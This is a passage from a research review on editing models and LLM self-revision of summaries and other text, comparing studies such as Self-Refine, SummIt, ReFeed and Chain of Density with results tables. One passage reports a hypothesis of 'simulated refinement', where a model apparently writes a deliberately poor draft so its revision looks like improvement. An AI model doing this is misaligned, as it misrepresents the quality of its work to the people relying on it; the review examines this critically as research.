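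Synthetic plans raised the average SARI score across the six editing tasks from 42.0 to 43.6. Almost four-fifths of the 1.6-point gain came from two tasks, grammar correction (54.8 to 59.0) and simplification (29.9 to 33.2). The score barely changed for removing biased wording, where PEER had already learned Wikipedia's shorthand.

The weakest part of the pipeline is the document search, which relied on new text that a real writer would not have yet. This is well justified for training, at least in principle, because a model trained on edits that its documents do not support learns to make things up. It is harder to defend for testing, because it favours documents that suit the edit, and a user's documents may not support the edit as well.

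### Corrections from people who read the draft

Researchers have since had a more direct source of edits, the changes that people make to a model's own drafts. These edits show what the model gets wrong, but some of them are also unsupported. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical visits for which a commercial product had drafted the notes and a clinician had corrected them. They estimate that more than 45% of the corrected notes contain at least one change that the model's inputs do not support. Such a change can be correct, because the clinician might have seen a laboratory result or spoken to the patient in the corridor, but a model trained on it still learns to state things it has no way of knowing.

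Because the real notes are private, Jeong and colleagues built a substitute dataset from 5,821 public hospital records. Three small open models drafted discharge summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the clinician's own summary. Training the small models on these edited summaries brought their drafts closer to the clinicians' summaries but also increased unsupported content. The researchers then undid the individual edits that lacked support or reflected one clinician's taste, and trained the models again. The models kept much of the improvement, and their drafts were largely supported by the sources. The edits were simulated, but a panel of nurse practitioners judged all 25 they reviewed to be reasonable.

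The models in that study learned to write better first drafts, without a revision step. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes three ways to use such data: train on the corrected text as a target, train the model to prefer the corrected text to its own draft, or penalise the model by the amount the user had to edit. All three can improve a single-pass writer, so good editing data is not by itself a reason to write in repeated steps.

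Annotators who can see the source avoid the problem of private knowledge. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers check 2,561 one-sentence news summaries by the summarisation model PEGASUS for factual errors. Workers explained each verdict and picked a sentence from the article as evidence. If they found an error, they wrote an instruction for fixing it, such as "Remove the information about Planet Earth II from the summary", and then made the smallest change that would correct the summary. About 71% of the summaries had at least one error.

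Their data also shows how finished text can teach a model to write inconsistent summaries. PEGASUS had learned from reference summaries written by journalists, which scored 0.62 on DAE, an automatic consistency checker. PEGASUS's own output scored 0.69, and the workers' corrected versions scored 0.90.

Liu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model, T0pp, on just 701 of the corrections and compared it with GPT-3.5, which they prompted but did not train. The table gives the DAE score and the word overlap with the worker's correction, which indicates how much of the summary the editor left unchanged.

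| Editor | Receives, besides the summary | DAE | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No editing) | | 0.704 | 76.0 |
| Trained T0pp | Article | 0.835 | 77.0 |
| Trained T0pp | Instruction | 0.857 | 87.5 |
| Trained T0pp | Article and instruction | 0.904 | 88.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Article | 0.892 | 36.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Article and instruction | 0.910 | 72.2 |
| Human worker | Article | 0.905 | 100 |

With a human instruction, the trained editor came close to the human score. In a separate check of 100 summaries, raters found 97% of its edited versions more consistent with the article than the originals. Without the instruction, it achieved only about two-thirds of the improvement, so finding the error was harder for it than fixing it. T0pp scored 0.867 when it wrote its own explanation of the error before editing, but 0.804 when it wrote its own instruction, which was worse than editing with no feedback.

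GPT-3.5 matched or beat the trained model on consistency, but it changed far more of the summary than it needed to. The extra changes hardly matter if faithfulness is the only aim, but they matter a lot to someone who wanted one wrong name fixed.

Professional editors can also supply corrections. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* draws on 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and trained writers improved, with about eight edits per passage. The researchers used 1,000 of these to train GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as editors, and also trained a small model to score writing quality. For each of 100 new drafts, the editor produced 20 revisions, and the scoring model discarded any that it rated below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random remaining revision and the top-scoring revision without knowing which was which. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58 respectively,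 where 1 is best.

A typical revision was thus only slightly better than the draft, even after the scoring model had removed the bad ones. Most of the gain came from making 20 attempts and choosing well among them. The study did not test whether 20 fresh drafts, ranked by the same scoring model, would have done as well. The paragraphs are fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and nobody checked them against sources.

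### Practice at later rounds, and learning from a score

Nearly all of this data covers a single round of editing. An editor that works in repeated steps must also edit its own half-edited texts, which may look unlike anything it trained on. *RLDE* (2026) gives this as a reason to distrust editors trained only on pairs of old and new versions, and proposes reinforcement learning, in which a model tries edits and gets a score for the result.

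In *Personalized Abstractive Summarization by Tri-agent Generation Pipeline*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on later rounds of editing helps. ChatGPT wrote a news summary, a small instructor model (700 million parameters) wrote an instruction for improving it, and ChatGPT followed the instruction. The instructor first learned from ideal instructions, which listed names and other keywords to add or remove so that the summary would match the published one. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the improvement in the edited summary's score. One version trained only on first drafts, and another also trained on summaries that had already been edited once. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the names and other entities in the summary match those in the published one.

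| Instructor's training data | Before editing | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round only | 44.15 | 47.99 | 48.65 | 48.99 |
| First and second rounds | 44.15 | 48.08 | 48.87 | 49.20 |

The extra data added about 0.2 points by the third round, too small a gain to rely on. With either version, about four-fifths of the total gain came in the first round, and word overlap with the published summary did not improve after that. An ideal instruction would have raised the score to 60.80 in one step, so the instructor's main weakness was choosing what to change. The score also measures coverage, so a summary could raise it without becoming more faithful.

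Xiao and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to write the instructions itself. On coverage, this left the summaries slightly worse than before (43.43). In Liu and colleagues' data on factual errors, ChatGPT's instructions produced more consistent summaries than the trained instructor's (0.834 against 0.803 on DAE), but those summaries were much further from the human corrections. Without special data, ChatGPT could look for factual errors but not predict which details a particular newspaper usually includes.

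Reinforcement learning can also reduce the need for matched pairs. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a model to tone down rude or confused arguments from online debates, a task with no large collection of edits to copy. They rewarded Llama 3.1 8B with a weighted sum of two scores:

reward = α × (how appropriate the edited argument is) + (1 − α) × (share of edits that look human)

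An edit counts as human-like if it passes three checks: it keeps the meaning of the sentence, it does not damage the grammar, and its pattern of kept, deleted and added words is typical of human editors. The checks rely on 172,692 real revisions from Wikipedia, arXiv and Wikinews, which are used to judge edits rather than as examples to imitate. For the grammar check, the researchers reversed human corrections to get examples of edits that make a sentence worse.

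Training raised the share of edits that passed all three checks from 54% to 67%. GPT-5, with only a prompt, reached 62%, and Gemini 2.5 reached 50%. The comparison favours the trained model because it was trained on the same checks that score it. GPT-5 did better on the task itself, with a classifier accepting 62% of the arguments after its edits, compared with 42% after the trained model's.

### ReFeed and the balance between qualities

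An editing model trained to fix one fault can cause another. For example, the easiest way to make a summary faithful is to delete content, which makes it less complete. In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) built training data meant to prevent this. They collected summaries that 13 models wrote of documents from seven sources, and used an automatic evaluator to mark unsupported sentences, missing key facts and unnecessary detail. This produced about 29,000 sets of document, summary and feedback.

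A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-preview, then worked through each case. It also received the best of the 13 summaries as a target, with guidelines to weigh the three qualities together, go back when a fix caused a new problem, and check whether the feedback was right. Yun and colleagues kept a case only if the revised summary had no factual errors, scored at least 0.5 on both completeness and conciseness, and improved on the original in all three respects. This left about 7,700 cases, roughly a quarter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the reasoning and revised summaries, and compared it with the same model using prompts alone.

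| Method (all with Llama 3.1 8B) | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| Prompt, faithfulness feedback only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| Prompt, completeness feedback only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Prompt, all feedback at once | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
| ReFeed | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 | 75.3 |

ReFeed improved all three qualities in one round, by 4.7, 13.6 and 7.0 points. The untrained model gained 2.1, 9.6 and 7.2 points with the same feedback, so most of the improvement did not depend on the special data. Training added about two points on average, and more than that on faithfulness. The same evaluation method, run with different models, produced the feedback, filtered the training data and scored the results. This could inflate ReFeed's scores, although Yun and colleagues report the same trend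 in human ratings.

Whether training helped depended on the reasoning in the data. A model trained on plainer reasoning, without the best summary as a goal or the guidelines on errors, got a combined score of 55.3 when given accurate feedback, below the untrained model's 57.0. ReFeed got 57.8 when trained on its full data and 57.1 when trained on about half of it.

### Whether large models still need editing data

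In 2022, language models needed training specifically on editing to edit well, at least if they were small. T0++ and Tk-Instruct started from the same base model as PEER but trained on broad collections of instructions, which for Tk-Instruct included grammar correction and simplification. They averaged 24.1 and 23.5 SARI on the six editing tasks, below the 28.9 for copying the input, while PEER averaged 42.0.

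Larger models have since closed most of that gap in carrying out an instruction. GPT-3.5 fixed factual errors from a prompt about as well as a trained editor. In Yun and colleagues' study, a 32-billion-parameter model with no training on editing summaries scored slightly higher than the student trained on data the larger model wrote (58.1 against 57.8). The student ran about four times as fast, which is reason enough to collect the data if a developer needs a small or private model.

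General models have also become a source of editing data. Diab's mixture included flawed drafts that Qwen2.5-32B and Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote from clean paragraphs. A developer can prompt such a model for a particular kind of flaw, such as an unsupported claim, whereas PEER-Undo, which did the same job, could only imitate the edits in Wikipedia.

Specialized training data still seems most useful where the model has to know what people want. On the benchmark from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, which asks which of two texts is better written, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 41% of the time, OpenAI's later o3 model 64%, and a small model trained on the professionals' edits 74%. Such data also seems useful for teaching restraint, since models without it tended to change more than the human editors did. The case is weaker for faithfulness, because a prompted model given the source already did well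 on the automatic checkers in 2023. The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5, and none of them tests a leading model from late 2026 with and without training on edits.

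## The case for prompting a general model to revise its own text

Anyone who trains an editing model has to collect drafts, corrections and sources for each kind of text it will handle. Some researchers think a capable general model makes this unnecessary. Such a model already follows written instructions, so a developer can ask it for a draft, then a critique, then a revision. To make the model look for different faults, the developer can change the prompt instead of collecting a new data set.

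The case for self-revision assumes that faults are easier to find in a finished text than to avoid while writing. Madaan and colleagues give the example of a person who writes "Send me the data ASAP", rereads the whole message, and replaces it with something politer without needing any new information.

### Seven tasks for one model

Madaan and colleagues tested this view with Self-Refine, the three-prompt loop described earlier. They put a few worked examples in each prompt to show the model what useful criticism looked like. They ran three OpenAI models on seven tasks and compared the final versions with the same models' single-pass output. The table gives the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the three.

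| Task | Measure | One pass | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | Comparisons won (%) | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Reply in a conversation | Comparisons won (%) | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Invent an acronym for a title | Comparisons won (%) | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts covered (%) | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Make a program more readable | Variables with suitable names (%) | 27.4 | 56.2 |
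| Make a program faster | Programs improved (%) | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solve a maths word problem | Problems solved (%) | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The average gain across tasks and models was about 20 points, but this average mixes two kinds of measurement. In the first three rows, each score is the percentage of direct comparisons that a version won, and the remaining comparisons were ties. A method that won 60% of comparisons and lost 40% would show a gain of 20 points, even if its texts were only slightly better. The researchers also judged 150 examples from each of these three tasks themselves, without knowing which version was which. They preferred the revised conversation replies in 48% of cases and the originals in 20%, and had no preference in the rest.

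The strongest support comes from the task of writing a sentence that includes 20 to 30 required concepts. A model can easily omit a few while writing, and can then check the finished sentence against the list. The average score across the three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three. Gains were smaller on the other two tasks with results by round, and most of the gain in making programs faster came from the first round.

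The feedback also worked better when it was specific. When the researchers replaced specific feedback with general advice such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", ChatGPT's score for reversing sentiment fell from 43.2 to 31.2, and with no feedback it fell to zero. The drop was much smaller for making programs faster, where the score was 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with general advice and 24.8 with none.

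Self-Refine barely improved maths results because the model rarely detected its own mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. GPT-3.5 did not improve with its own feedback, but its score rose by 4.8 points when an outside signal identified the wrong answers.

Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases, in maths and program speed, where revision failed to help. In 33% of them the feedback misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it proposed the wrong fix. The model applied good feedback incorrectly in only 6%. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they studied factual corrections by a trained editing model, which had more trouble finding an error than fixing it.

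The method also needs a sufficiently capable model. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, could write first drafts but could not reliably produce feedback in the required form. Even when the researchers supplied the feedback, the model often repeated its old answer or made up a conversation instead of revising its draft.

Revision could also help simply because the model gets more attempts. The Self-Refine paper tested this by having ChatGPT write four independent answers and asking people to compare the revised answer with all four. People still preferred the revised one. The method can take up to nine model calls, so the comparison did not equalize compute, but the result suggests that the feedback contributed something.

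None of the seven tasks requires a text to agree with a source document, so the results provide little evidence about faithfulness. The maths result is discouraging, though. A plausible wrong detail in a summary is probably more like a wrong step in a calculation than a word missing from a list, because it is hard to spot from the wording alone.

### Revising news summaries

Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *SummIt*, applied the same idea to summaries. Their system, SummIt, runs two copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The summariser writes the summary and the evaluator scores it from 1 to 5 and recommends changes. The researchers found that free-form criticism worked much less well than a fixed list of operations, so they allowed only five:

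- **Add** a piece of information.
- **Remove** a piece of information.
- **Rephrase** a piece of information.
- **Simplify**, which means shorten the summary.
- **Keep** the summary unchanged.

These recommendations are edit plans like PEER's, except that they come from a prompt instead of training on editors' comments. The evaluator may only ask for information that appears in the document and is instructed to keep the summary short. The loop ends when the evaluator writes a stop marker or after a set number of rounds.

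The researchers tested SummIt on 1,000 news articles each from CNN/DailyMail, which pairs articles with short lists of highlights, and XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. People also rated the summaries from 1 to 5 and picked their favourite from five systems, including three older ones.

| Measure | CNN/DailyMail, one pass | CNN/DailyMail, SummIt | XSum, one pass | XSum, SummIt |
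|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge's score (1–5) | 3.46 | 4.33 | 3.47 | 4.24 |
| ROUGE-1 | 39.4 | 36.5 | 21.6 | 21.9 |
| Readers' favourite | 34% | 52% | 24% | 38% |
| Readers' overall rating (1–5) | 4.01 | 4.09 | 3.92 | 3.96 |
| Readers' consistency rating (1–5) | 4.01 | 4.12 | 3.93 | 4.05 |
| Readers' conciseness rating (1–5) | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.87 | 3.72 |

The judge's score is the least informative row because the judge was also the evaluator in the revision loop. SummIt keeps revising until the summary satisfies this evaluator, so a higher score mostly shows that the loop worked as designed. On CNN/DailyMail, the judge's score rose by 0.87 and the readers' overall rating rose by 0.08, on scales of the same length.

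The evaluator also seems to have judged length differently from readers. When the researchers removed the "simplify" operation, the score it gave fell to 3.55, barely above the 3.46 for a single pass, so nearly all of the gain depended on letting the model shorten its text. Readers, however, rated the revised summaries as slightly less concise than the originals.

The readers' choices are better evidence for revision, with a large rise from 34% to 52% on CNN/DailyMail and a similar rise on XSum. Since the average ratings hardly moved, the revised summaries were probably a little better in many cases, which is enough to win a choice between similar texts. The drop in ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail matters less because that score measures overlap with highlights that the researchers consider poor references.

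### When the model also gets the facts

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the loop makes summaries more faithful. They used a program called OpenIE to extract facts from the article as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (council, expects, ten weeks), and gave the triples to both the summariser and the evaluator. For comparison, they gave ChatGPT the same triples and had it write in a single pass. FactCC and DAE are the automatic consistency checkers described earlier, and all the figures are for XSum.

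| Method | FactCC | DAE | LLM judge's score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 28.0 | 10.3 | 3.47 | 21.6 |
| SummIt | 36.0 | 33.0 | 4.24 | 21.9 |
| One pass with extracted facts | 51.7 | 93.7 | 3.85 | 22.0 |
| SummIt with extracted facts | 47.2 | 90.4 | 4.95 | 19.7 |

Revision without the extracted facts raised FactCC by 8 points, while giving those facts to a single-pass writer raised it by almost 24. Adding revision to the writer with the facts then lowered FactCC by more than 4 points and also lowered DAE. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated refinement with the extractor improves faithfulness, but the table shows that the improvement came from the extractor and that a single pass with the extracted facts produced the most faithful summaries.

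This suggests that revision partly made up for a poorly informed first draft. The evaluator reads the same article as the summariser, so it can only catch what the summariser overlooked. The list of facts improves the draft, which leaves fewer errors to catch. Each rewrite can still introduce new errors, so once a draft is mostly sound, another round may add more errors than it removes.

In the last row, the judge's score reached 4.95 out of 5, the highest in the table, while the scores from both consistency checkers were falling. A loop that stops when its own evaluator gives a high enough score would have no basis for choosing the more faithful version.

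The size of these differences is uncertain. FactCC is wrong about a quarter of the time, and chance alone could normally produce a gap of up to about 4 points on 1,000 articles. The jump in DAE from 10.3 to 93.7 is too large to treat as a gain in accuracy alone. A summariser with a list of triples probably copies more of the article's wording, which may raise its scores regardless of accuracy. This would favour both systems that received the facts, so it does not obviously explain why the revised summaries scored lower.

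### Edits that follow the feedback but do not help

The researchers also asked annotators to examine SummIt's edits one round at a time. About 90% of the edits followed the evaluator's recommendations. After two or more rounds, the annotators judged that only about 50% to 60% of the edits improved the summary. That share fell with further rounds, but the evaluator kept recommending changes.

Zhang and colleagues call this over-correction. The model revises towards its own idea of a good summary, which differs from what people want. The figures do not show how many of the unhelpful edits were harmful and how many made no difference. If most were harmful, the later rounds gained almost nothing overall.

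In one of their examples, a summary of a BBC article reported that Welsh hospitals might have to put emergency care ahead of non-urgent surgery in winter, and that two hospitals, in Swansea and Bridgend, had already cancelled operations. The evaluator approved of the content but recommended removing the hospitals' names to save space. In the next version, this became "some surgical procedures have already been cancelled". The new summary is shorter and still faithful, but less useful to a patient in Swansea.

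The 90% figure fits the failures that Madaan and colleagues studied, since in both cases the model was good at carrying out instructions but worse at choosing them. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a person help decide when to stop. Yun and colleagues say that methods that separate criticism from rewriting are known to over-correct summaries written by language models, which is partly why they built their own revision data.

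### Three prompts or one

A developer can ask for the draft, the criticism and the rewrite in three separate prompts, or use one prompt that asks for all three in a single response. *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on 100 pairs of a BBC article, about 1,000 to 1,200 words long, and a requirement for its summary. A requirement might ask for particular information, a format such as bullet points, or an overview. GPT-4 judged each summary against one that GPT-4 had written in a single pass.

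| GPT-4 summary | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three prompts, final version | 77 | 14 | 9 | 174 |
| One prompt with three steps, final version | 53 | 29 | 18 | 146 |
| One prompt with three steps, draft only | 34 | 40 | 26 | 126 |
| Single pass (baseline) | | | | 113 |

The result of 77 wins to 9 losses is weaker evidence for separate prompts, and for revision in general, than it looks, because the revised summaries were 54% longer than the baseline. They won 57 comparisons and lost 5 on missing information, as one would expect from longer texts, but won only 19 and lost 42 on irrelevant information. Revision mostly added material, some of which the requirement had not asked for. The judge was also the same version of GPT-4 that wrote the summaries, and such judges may favour length.

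Weaker models gained less. GPT-3.5's summaries won 12 comparisons against GPT-4's single-pass summaries before revision and 21 after it, with almost no change in length. Mixtral, an open model, went from 18 wins to 27. In the judge's view, revision helped all three models, but the weaker ones still fell short of a single pass by GPT-4.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the single prompt produces "simulated refinement", in which the model writes a deliberately poor draft so that it has something to correct. Their evidence is indirect. With GPT-3.5, the final version from the single prompt did no better than an ordinary first draft (12 wins and 75 losses, compared with 12 wins and 66 losses for the first draft). Yet the criticism within that output scored much higher on an automatic measure of accuracy and completeness, 52.5 against 24.8 for the separate prompts. One would expect this pattern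 if the model had planted the faults, making them easy to spot.

GPT-4 does not seem to have written a bad draft on purpose, since its draft from the single prompt beat the ordinary single-pass summary slightly more often than it lost. A model prompted to revise its draft may also write that draft less carefully. The experiment cannot distinguish carelessness from deliberate mistakes, but either would make the improvement from draft to final version overstate the benefit of revising, so the fair comparison is between the final version and an ordinary single-pass summary.

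Two postgraduate students also compared the two ways of prompting on 30 of the pairs. With GPT-4, they preferred the summaries from separate prompts 14 times and the others 8 times, with 8 ties. They did not compare either kind of summary with a single-pass one, so the 77 to 9 result depends entirely on the automatic judge.

### Adding detail without adding length

Longer summaries can look better simply because they contain more, so it helps to study revision with the length held constant. *From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) does this with a prompt called Chain of Density, which asks GPT-4 for five summaries of a news article in one output. In each step, the model names one to three specific details, such as people, places or dates, that the last summary lacked, and rewrites the summary to include them in the same number of words. It must keep all the earlier details,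 so it has to merge sentences and cut filler.

The four lead researchers each read all five versions for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and chose their favourite. GPT-4 also rated the versions from 1 to 5. Density here is the number of named entities per token.

| Step | Entities | Density | Readers' first choices | GPT-4: informative | GPT-4: coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.34 | 4.96 |
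| 2 | 8.7 | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.62 | 4.92 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.67 | 4.84 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.74 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.73 | 4.61 |

Readers liked some added detail, but not too much. Step 2 won the most votes of any single step, although 61% of votes went to step 3 or later, and the last step was the second least popular. In a summary about a cyberattack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde, step 3 squeezed in the number of homes the network reaches and the name of a partner organisation, but readers preferred step 2, which was easier to follow. Agreement among readers was low, at 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

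Adams and colleagues infer that people want a density of about 0.15, close to the 0.151 of human-written summaries and above the 0.122 of an ordinary GPT-4 summary. However, the readers never saw the ordinary summaries. The prompt also tells the model to make the first version long and vague and to pad it with phrases like "this article discusses". Step 1 is therefore poor by design, and its low share of votes does not show whether revision improves a normal first draft. The experiment is better evidence about when to stop revising. When the model was repeatedly told to add detail, the best stopping point came well before the last step. GPT-4's overall ratings would not have identified that point, because they were nearly flat from step 2 onwards (4.58, 4.57, 4.61 and 4.58).

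### What newer models have changed

All of these experiments used models from 2022 to early 2024. Yuan and Haopeng Zhang, who had also worked on SummIt, repeated the comparison with newer models in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025). They used 100 documents from each of eight collections, covering news, dialogue, Reddit posts, how-to guides, scientific papers, novels and tables of results. GPT-4.1 summarized the documents both in one pass and through a loop much like SummIt's. Yuan and Zhang also tested OpenAI's reasoning models with the single-pass prompt.

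BERTScore, like ROUGE, compares a summary with a human-written one, but it measures similarity of meaning. SummaC and AlignScore automatically estimate how well the source supports the summary. The table shows averages over the eight collections, first with instructions alone and then with two example summaries in the prompt.

| Method | ROUGE | BERTScore | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
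| *Instructions only* | | | | |
| GPT-4.1, one pass | 19.2 | 85.2 | 34.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1, revision loop | 19.8 | 85.7 | 31.7 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5, one pass | 17.0 | 82.5 | 34.5 | 72.9 |
| *With two examples* | | | | |
| GPT-4.1, one pass | 21.6 | 85.0 | 35.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1, revision loop | 21.6 | 86.3 | 31.1 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5, one pass | 18.4 | 83.6 | 35.9 | 70.0 |

Revision made GPT-4.1's summaries slightly more like the human ones, by about half a point on each measure when the prompt had no examples, but it mostly made them less faithful. SummaC fell in all eight collections, with or without examples. The average 12-point drop in AlignScore is less convincing, because most of it comes from CNN/DailyMail, where the score fell from 83.5 to 8.5. Without that collection the drop is about 3 points, and with two examples AlignScore rose slightly. The revised summaries were also about 10% longer,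 which gives them more room for unsupported material.

In SummIt (2023), revision raised GPT-3.5's scores on both consistency checkers, at least when the model had no extracted facts. But in the GPT-4.1 study, revision consistently lowered scores on one of the two checkers. This is likely because GPT-4.1's first drafts contain fewer errors to fix, while each rewrite still risks adding new ones. The studies used different checkers, so this explanation is uncertain.

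A GPT-based judge did not detect the loss of faithfulness, giving GPT-4.1's single-pass summaries 4.97 out of 5 for faithfulness and the revised ones 4.99. Two doctoral students who rated a sample from five of the systems gave scores between 3.98 and 4.42. They did not rate the output of the revision loop, so their ratings cannot confirm the loss. They rated GPT-5's single-pass summaries the most faithful (4.42, against 4.22 for GPT-4.1) and the most complete, but also the least concise.

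GPT-5 may already do some drafting and criticism in its internal reasoning, so a separate loop could be redundant. However, when Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high on three of the collections, AlignScore fell steadily and similarity to the human summaries stayed the same. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AlignScore was highest at a middle setting on all three and fell at higher settings.

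A more modest approach is to revise only the drafts that need it. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, had a model score each summary from 1 to 5 on clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. If any score fell below 4, the model received the scores and the reasons for them and tried again, up to three times. The system then returned the version whose lowest score was highest.

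Average scores rose by 0.5% or less across all the summaries, but much more among those that started weak. The accuracy of weak CNN summaries rose from 3.20 to 4.25, and the coverage of weak Daily Mail summaries rose from 3.00 to 4.17. Weak summaries must therefore have been rare. If they were the only ones that changed, they made up about one in fifty of the CNN summaries.

Part of that recovery would probably have happened without useful feedback, because a summary with an unusually low score tends to score higher on a second attempt, and the system kept the best-scoring version. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their loop with writing a fresh summary whenever the first one scored badly.

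Readers also compared the first and final summaries of 90 documents. They preferred the final version overall 89% of the time and for coverage 97% of the time, but for accuracy only 62% and for clarity 46%. As in the earlier studies, revision was best at adding missing content. These figures are hard to reconcile with the automatic scores, because a loop that rarely changes a summary should have given readers mostly identical pairs. The paper also gives the number of readers as three in one place and 29 in another, so the comparison should be repeated before anyone relies on the 89% figure.

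Selective revision also depends on a critic that can recognise a weak summary. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by comparing automatic scores with human ones. On short news articles, a majority vote of three small open models agreed with people about accuracy better than any older measure, with a rank correlation of 0.84 against 0.65 for the best of those measures. On scientific papers of about 27,000 words, the best combination of models reached only 0.40, while the SummaC metric reached 0.70. A model that revises its own summary of a long paper may therefore give the worst errors a passing score and leave them uncorrected.

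## The case that revision needs information from outside the model

A model that criticises its own draft can improve it only if the criticism is right. In the Self-Refine experiments, models rarely detected their own maths mistakes, and in LLM-ReSum they were poor judges of summaries of long scientific papers. Some researchers conclude from such failures that a model rarely finds its own errors, so revision helps reliably only when it uses information the model did not already have, such as a test result, a retrieved document or a person's complaint.

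### The argument and the main objection

The argument runs as follows:

1. A revision loop has to find an error before it can correct it.
2. A model that has made an error will often approve it on a second look, because the same model, with the same inputs, produces both the text and the criticism.
3. A critic that cannot tell good passages from bad ones will also recommend changes to passages that were correct, so more rounds can do harm.
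4. Models carry out specific instructions well.
5. Revision is therefore reliable only when the feedback contains information that the writer lacked.

The SummIt and Self-Refine experiments support the claim about instructions, since the models in both mostly carried out the feedback they received. The claim that models approve their own errors is easier to dispute, because spotting an error can be easier than avoiding it. When a model writes "after a storm" in the library summary, it is choosing a plausible next phrase while keeping track of everything else. A later check can be limited to whether the notice mentions a storm, a simpler question that the model can answer from the notice it already has.

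Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identify this idea as the hypothesis behind self-correction and review the evidence for it up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no reliable demonstration that a prompted model can correct its own best answers with its own feedback on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as questions whose answer is a list, where the model can check each item separately. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after large-scale training on corrections. They conclude that producing the feedback is the main obstacle.

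They also say that, for a fair test, the first answer must be the best the system can produce with the information it has. If a system uses a search engine only while revising, an improvement may come from the search, which the system could have done before writing. Running a program is different, because the program has to be written first. The condition matters a great deal for summaries, because the source document is available from the start.

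### Evidence from reasoning problems

The best-known experiments are in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again. In one version, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. In the other, the researchers checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as the model was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school maths problems and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

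| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Loop stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Reviewing lowered accuracy in every row, but using the known answers to stop the loop at the right moment raised it. The known answers only prevented the model from abandoning a correct answer, which Huang and colleagues see as the key to successful self-correction. Part of the gain in the last column arises because a model that tries again only when it is wrong will sometimes guess right, especially on multiple-choice questions.

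GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. On the multiple-choice questions, the wrong options often look relevant, and a prompt to look for problems may push the model towards one. Three review prompts, including one that said the answer might be correct or incorrect, failed to raise GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy.

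Huang and colleagues also re-examined Madaan and colleagues' finding that revision helps when a model has to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of them, whereas the feedback step asked which were missing. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts in one pass and 61.1% after revision. When Huang and colleagues told it at the start to include all the concepts, it covered 81.8% in one pass, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. Most of the apparent self-correction came from the feedback step supplying a missing instruction, which helped more when it was in the first prompt.

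### Why prose needs separate evidence

Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning. They note that models can judge some qualities of a text, such as whether it is inappropriate, much better than a chain of reasoning. They also note that earlier work had successfully used self-correction to change style.

Self-correction could be easier for summaries than for maths problems. A model can check a summary by comparing each claim with the source document, but it may have to solve a maths problem again to check its answer. A summary also divides into separate claims, like the list answers on which Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction works. However, a good summary has no single right form, so a model that keeps looking for improvements can always find something to change.

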